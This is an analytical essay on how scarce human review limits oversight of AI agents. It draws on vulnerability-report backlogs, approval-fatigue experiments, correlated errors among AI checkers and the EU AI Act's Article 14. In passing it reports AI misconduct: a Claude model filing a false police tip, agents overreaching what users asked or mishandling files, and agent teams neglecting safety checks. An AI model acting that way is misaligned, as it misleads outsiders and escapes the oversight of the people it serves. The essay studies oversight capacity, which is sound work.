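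Checking may not have to fall behind AI, either. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology", but the paper's own equations allow better tools to make checking easier by revealing mistakes sooner. The gap need not widen if those tools improve as fast as AI does, though the model doesn't establish whether they will.

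Better measurements would help. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose ways to track how far AI has automated AI research and whether people's ability to oversee that research is keeping up. They warn that existing data, mostly scores on tests of AI's abilities, may not reflect what happens in real workplaces.

### A backlog of software flaws

The clearest case from 2026 is Anthropic's search for security flaws with its AI model Mythos, which it initially released only to selected organisations. Anthropic said it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May, according to figures relayed by longform.social, Mythos had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical, and six outside security firms had assessed 1,752 (28%) of them.

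Of every 100 reports assessed, about 91 described real flaws, but only 62 of those were as serious as Mythos had suggested. That is a good success rate for an automated search, but somebody still has to read thousands of reports because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. Anthropic, quoted by devtake, said progress is now "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch".

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 that maintainers had fixed, across 113 projects. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) that by November the ledger listed 217 fixed flaws and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. At about 40 fixes a month, the average over the first five months, clearing those reports would take ten years.

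The true figure is probably lower, because maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and some reports were recent. Besides checking, the backlog also includes writing each repair, making sure it breaks nothing else and releasing it. The 28% figure from May is therefore the better measure of how far human checking had fallen behind.

VulnCheck also found more withdrawn or duplicate reports than fixed flaws, and questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90% of its findings were valid. A duplicate can describe a real flaw that somebody had already reported, so the count does not refute the claim. But duplicates take maintainers' time without making anyone safer. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a security flaw.

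By contrast, a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser in April contained 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found, devtake reports, which is more than the whole ledger had recorded by November. Anthropic says that Oracle, a large software company, was also finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These organisations pay engineers to do the work, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. The shortage of checkers in the ledger may therefore have more to do with who pays for maintenance than with how fast people can think. Hiring some of those volunteers full time could help more than running another scan.

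### Conference papers, code and a false police tip

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, publicly lists 1,665 submissions for its 2027 meeting, up from about 800. If the number of reviewers rose by 10%, they could spend only about half as much time on each paper as before.

The organisers wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under the authors' names, and asked for a video of an author explaining the work. The doubling came despite these rules, which should have put some people off. We can't tell from it how much AI contributed to the increase, and more authors may also mean more potential reviewers. But the case fits the model well, because producing a plausible paper has become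 easier much faster than judging one has.

The limit in the rules also reduces the number of papers, as the FAA reduces the number of flights when it has too few controllers. The video gives reviewers a quick way to judge whether the author understands the proof.

Google DeepMind's figures on its own programming are weaker evidence about checking than they seem. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the company counted a change as fully autonomous if a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. Only 11.9% of changes met that standard, and the 88% is the remainder.

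By this measure, a change can therefore count as needing a human because an engineer typed three short instructions, while another can count as autonomous even if an engineer then spent an hour reviewing it. To test the model, the company would have to publish how long people spent checking each change and how many faults they missed.

The figures do show why a laboratory that writes most of its code with AI may not speed up much. Huxiu reports that AI wrote 91.3% of the changes, but if people spent no time on the autonomous changes and as long as ever on the rest, their total work would fall by only 12%. AI surely saved them some time on the rest too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. But the next month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was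 a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If human involvement was slowing the laboratory in September, it may not do so for long.

AI agents also act outside the companies that run them, so the first person to check their work may be an outsider. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the incident had taken two months to come to light and reach the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but a more convincing one might have led a detective to investigate an innocent person.

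This is weak evidence of a shortage of checkers. The reports do not separate the time Anthropic took to discover the tip from the time it took to tell the police, and Anthropic may not have assigned anyone to look. The incident does show that even a company with plenty of expertise can let an AI's action go unexamined for weeks. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That reduced the number of actions that could hurt outsiders without requiring Anthropic to train more checkers.

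### When a computer can check the answer

The best argument that checking need not stay scarce comes from mathematics. People or AI systems can write a mathematical statement and its proof in a computer language called Lean. A small program then tests whether every step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof, or on how persuasive the explanation sounds.

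This stops human work from growing with AI output. If an AI writes 1,000 faulty proofs and one correct one, Lean can reject the faulty ones before anybody reads them. A human referee might need months to check a long proof and could still overlook a mistake. In the model, the time until mistakes show falls almost to zero, and the referee's experience no longer affects that part of the cost.

Other fields have partial equivalents. An AI that reports a security flaw can include a short program that triggers the flaw, and a maintainer can run it in seconds. The FAA's scheduling software found breaches of fatigue rules without anyone reading the schedules line by line. Thang Luong, who leads an AI mathematics project at Google DeepMind, has said that his field could serve as a testbed for the rest of science. If AI can learn to provide this kind of evidence for more of its work, people could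 check much more in the same time.

Catalini and colleagues have an answer to this, but it weakens their claim. Once a machine can do a check, such as running an automatic test on code, they count it as part of ordinary production. Human checking then means only what machines cannot yet check, so it remains scarce partly by definition. The practical questions are how much of that work is left and how dangerous it is.

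In much of science, a great deal of checking can't be done by software. No program can establish that a drug reverses scarring in a patient's liver. Cells take time to grow, and many scientists already struggle to get time in the facilities they need. Google DeepMind concludes that the gap between ideas and tests is widening in most disciplines. Automated laboratories may help, but they are expensive and suit only some fields. Training more experts would not remove the shortage, because it is partly a shortage of equipment and time.

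### Proving the right thing

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote down, which may not be the one they meant. Suppose a call centre wants to prove that its software never connects two callers to the same dispatcher at the same time. A program that never connects anyone meets this requirement. The proof would be correct, but the software would be useless because the statement didn't also require that every caller reach a dispatcher.

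Mathematicians can make subtler versions of the same mistake. It is true that every whole number that is both even and odd is divisible by seven, because no such number exists. If a complicated definition accidentally describes nothing, an AI can prove impressive theorems about it, and Lean will accept them.

A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and check that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, which can be hundreds of times longer. Mathematicians can also share the work by building on a common library of definitions that many of them have already examined. So mathematicians still save work, even though some human judgment is needed. That need is a bigger obstacle in the jobs described earlier, because nobody has a complete formal definition of a safe ward or a well-handled call. For example,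 a schedule can satisfy every fatigue rule and still leave one controller covering two positions on a busy evening.

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Luong warned of "proof indigestion", in which AI makes breakthroughs faster than people can review them, and some mathematicians complain that AI-written proofs are too long and hard to follow. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and choose the next questions. The STOC video tests this kind of understanding, which a computer-checked proof cannot demonstrate. Google DeepMind suggests that young scientists' training may need periods of work without AI to help them develop it.

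If lives depend on the result, someone also has to understand when it stops applying. A proof that software always keeps aircraft apart might assume that the software receives fresh radar data every few seconds. That assumption would have failed when the Philadelphia controllers' screens went blank in 2025. The proof would still have been valid, but it would have helped only if someone knew about the assumption and had planned for the radar to fail.

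## Deciding where limited human oversight of AI goes

Few AI outputs come with a proof that a computer can check. People have to judge most of the rest, and because skilled checkers are scarce, an organisation has to choose what they look at. It can start by working out a budget:

share of outputs reviewed = reviewer minutes ÷ (number of outputs × minutes per proper review)

Suppose a company's AI agents take 24,000 actions a day, such as running commands, changing files and sending messages. Ten reviewers each spend six hours a day checking them, and a proper check takes six minutes. The reviewers can properly check 600 actions a day, or 2.5% of the total. If a person must approve every action, the reviewers have nine seconds for each. Checking them all properly would take 400 reviewers.

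The time a proper review takes is the hardest of these figures to find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people did short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they failed, although some of the extra time probably went on the repair.

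An employer could better judge how long a review should take by timing reviewers on planted cases, like the ones airports use. Asking reviewers whether they had enough time would not work, because they can miss a fault and still feel confident. In 79% of the tasks where participants left the fault in place, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Approving every request

Many coding agents ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. In theory, the user reviews every risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless.

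In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each one's session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that could have done serious damage on a real computer. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's AI checker blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was making the case for its own checker, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects.

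Developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 of them for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than the others for six of the seven kinds of action. The sample was not representative, but it gives no evidence that people naturally take more care when lives are at stake. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

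Some users stop reading an agent's requests for approval because there are too many, and others read them but cannot tell what they mean. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may simply be tired.

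Sending reviewers fewer requests could make oversight safer if tiredness is causing their mistakes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one. The share of dangerous actions that went ahead fell from 57% when the reviewer saw every action to 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions. The result depends on the assumed rate of tiring, and no real people took part. Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on, but they were already missing most dangerous commands at the start, so tiredness explains only part of the problem.

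An experiment suggests that sending people fewer approval requests is not enough to improve oversight. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that tried to take 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of those seven. Another group first set their own standing rules and received only 11 requests on average, but blocked about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for most kinds of action, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Some of these were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and people may have welcomed the help.

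People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it, not only by approving its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic showing that experienced users more often let agents act without asking, but also interrupt them more often. Users also seem to engage more with large decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Reviewing one plan might therefore be a better use of six minutes than approving 40 commands, although the agent may later depart from the plan.

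### Four ways to use the same 60 hours

The company with ten reviewers could check only high-stakes actions, check a random sample, have an AI system check actions first, or limit what its agents may do. The table compares these options using invented figures. It assumes that 24 of the 24,000 daily actions are dangerous and, optimistically, that a reviewer who has six minutes for an action always recognises whether it is dangerous.

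| Response | What people check each day | Dangerous actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions only | 600 that a rule selects, including 18 of the dangerous ones | 6 |
| Random sample | 600 chosen at random | 23 or 24 |
| AI checks first | About 260 that the AI flags, and 340 of the others at random | 2 or 3 |
| Limit on output | All 600 that the agents are allowed to take | 0 |

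The first option depends on how well the rule picks out high-stakes actions, and people may not agree on which ones those are. Turan had an AI model label 125 difficult actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. A company that took the cautious view would have to review 80 of the actions instead of 38, which would take about twice as many hours. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated ones did. A rule can also miss harm that builds up from many small actions, none of which looks serious by itself.

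Random sampling looks almost useless in the table because it mainly measures how common errors are and seldom prevents them. If one output in 1,000 has an error, 500 random checks have a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 checks, or five days' work for the ten reviewers. In that time the agents would take about 120 dangerous actions, and the reviewers would see about three of them. If reviewers recognised errors only as often as Dissanayake's participants fixed them, they would need about 7,600 checks, or nearly 13 days, for a 95% chance of recognising at least one.

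Sampling therefore suits mistakes that someone can still correct a week later, such as a wrongly removed video, but it is a poor defence against an agent that deletes a customer database. The company should still keep some random checks whichever option it chooses, because they can reveal what a high-stakes rule or an AI checker is missing. In the third row of the table, the 340 random checks would find a missed dangerous action about once a month.

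That row assumes that the AI checker flags 90% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. Reviewers then need about 26 of their 60 hours to check the flagged actions. Their workload depends heavily on the share of harmless actions flagged. At 5%, they would receive about 1,220 actions a day, twice as many as they could check properly.

Of the options in the table, limiting output prevents the most harm, but it reduces the agents' work to 2.5% of its former level. In practice a company would limit only the riskiest step. For instance, agents could draft any number of messages or code changes but release only those that people had checked.

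The company could also limit what its agents can reach. Nobody has to check whether an agent deleted the customer database if the agent has no access to it. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions were restricted, visible or easy to undo. People also have more time to check an action they can undo, so making actions reversible can relieve reviewers without the company hiring more of them.

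### When one AI checks another

A company might use two AI checkers in the hope that each will catch what the other misses. If each misses 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But some faults are hard for both. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where p and q are the shares of faults that the two checkers miss and r is the correlation between their misses:

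share missed by both = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

If p and q are both 10% and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that both checkers miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Of 1,000 faults, 55 would get past both checkers, whereas the company would expect only 10 if it assumed the checkers were independent. The second checker is still worth having, since one checker alone would miss 100.

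Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations by having 15 AI models judge simple true-or-false claims. The models' answers had an average correlation of about 0.25. At that correlation, two checkers that each miss 10% of problems would both miss the same 3.25%. The claims were much simpler than an agent's actions, so two models from the same list might share more or fewer mistakes on real work.

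Using models from different developers may not help much. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity, the correlation between mistakes was 0.36 for pairs from the same family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second method of reading the activity. Each model's error rate mattered more than its family. A buyer should therefore ask how many faults a checker misses before asking who made it.

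Better models may make the problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Adding many more checkers does not solve it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

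People make different mistakes from AI, which can make a person a useful second checker, but not if the person makes too many mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI checker missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had also approved 110 of those. Adding the testers to the AI would therefore have stopped only six more commands, even though the correlation between the two sets of misses was only about 0.09.

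People are more useful where they know something the checker does not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The user could have corrected that mistake at once. The company said its checker was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

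### Teams of agents

Several AI agents working together may check less than one working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that would decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the test data made it impossible to do both. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same AI model.

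With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught (sensitivity) was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore cannot assume that a team that did well on one task will do well on another.

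Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem when they did. On the sepsis task, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Agents tended to work only on the part they had been given. Neither having them review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped.

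Naming one agent as safety lead and letting it change any part of the software usually helped. The most reliable arrangement also had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

Carelessness may explain only part of the gap, because software that caught fewer cases also cost less and the teams may have given more weight to cost. The researchers tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to judge the agents' behavior. But their remedy is cheap enough for any company to try. It may also suit human reviewers, because each could check their share of an AI system's actions properly while no one asks whether the whole system is safe.

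### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws and policies permit a risky AI system on condition that a person oversees it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that this condition can do harm. Its first point is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They accept wrong advice and reject good advice, and explaining how an algorithm works often makes them trust it more even when it is wrong. Some studies found that automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check.

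His second point follows from the first. If the overseer catches few errors, the requirement makes a faulty system look acceptable without making it much safer. It also moves the blame from the managers who chose the system to the employee who used it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

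Green wants agencies to justify a system in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval. An agency without that evidence could not use the system.

One reply is that overseers sometimes succeed. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of the evidence on both sides also doesn't closely reflect real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies either use artificial checking tasks or discuss oversight in the abstract.

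Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree with much of Green's diagnosis but still think people have to supervise AI agents while they run, because no test beforehand can cover everything an agent might do. They recommend that developers add pauses and displays that help supervisors catch up with what an agent has done, and that employers train supervisors, rotate them and protect their skills. These are sensible ideas from older research on automation, but the paper does not test them.

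Which side is right depends on what would happen without the requirement. An overseer who catches one error in seven does some good if the agency would use the algorithm anyway. But if the promise of oversight persuades the agency to adopt a bad algorithm, that promise partly causes the six errors the overseer misses. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person judging each decision as the algorithm makes it, so his argument has less force against random audits or limits on output, which don't depend on one employee spotting an error in nine seconds.

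### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law of the kind Green criticises. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text on human oversight, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
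- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely, for example with a button

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although exceptions are possible for police, border, migration and asylum work. Separate confirmation matters because two people can miss the same things, just as two AI models can, and their mistakes are likely to be more similar if the second person sees the first one's answer.

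The law calls for awareness of automation bias, but Green's evidence suggests that awareness alone does little to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for the problem between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify how long a review should take or how many outputs one person may oversee. An organisation could give its overseer training, a clear display and a stop button, then send that person 24,000 actions a day to review. A regulator could reasonably argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that rate. The argument would be easier to make if organisations had to publish how much time their overseers have and how many actions they must review.

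They have time to work them out, because an amendment to the Act postponed these duties. According to an annotated edition of *Article 14*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by Annex I, which deals with products such as medical devices.

### Who pays for the hours

Under the Act, the provider pays to build the controls, while the organisation using the system supplies the overseers. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide for companies, explains that the organisation must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider can therefore advertise the hours its product saves without counting the hours customers spend checking it.

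Those hours come from expensive staff. *The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026) argues that firms need their most experienced staff to check AI's work but will be tempted to give the job to juniors or treat it as a formality. It adds that reviewers whose pay depends on speed will approve too much, and recommends holding them accountable for the errors they miss. Holding them accountable is fair only if they had time to find the errors. Otherwise the firm is doing what Green describes, blaming the reviewer for a decision managers made when they set the budget.

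Suppose each reviewer in the earlier example costs $60 an hour. A six-minute check then costs $6, and the ten reviewers cost $3,600 a day, or 15 cents for each of the 24,000 actions. If an average action saves the company $2 in labor, the agents save $48,000 a day. Checking every action properly would cost three times that, but the company could check a third of them without spending more than it saves. Its decision to check only 2.5% is therefore partly a choice about profit, though it may also be unable to find enough qualified reviewers to check many more.

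AI checks look much cheaper than human ones. Anthropic no longer charges most subscribers for the extra computing its checker uses in Claude Code, while each human check still costs them $6. This gives companies a reason to replace human checks even where people do better, such as when the user knows what they meant to allow.

Some of the review work falls on outsiders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software. A company could pay them for their time, as it does its own reviewers.
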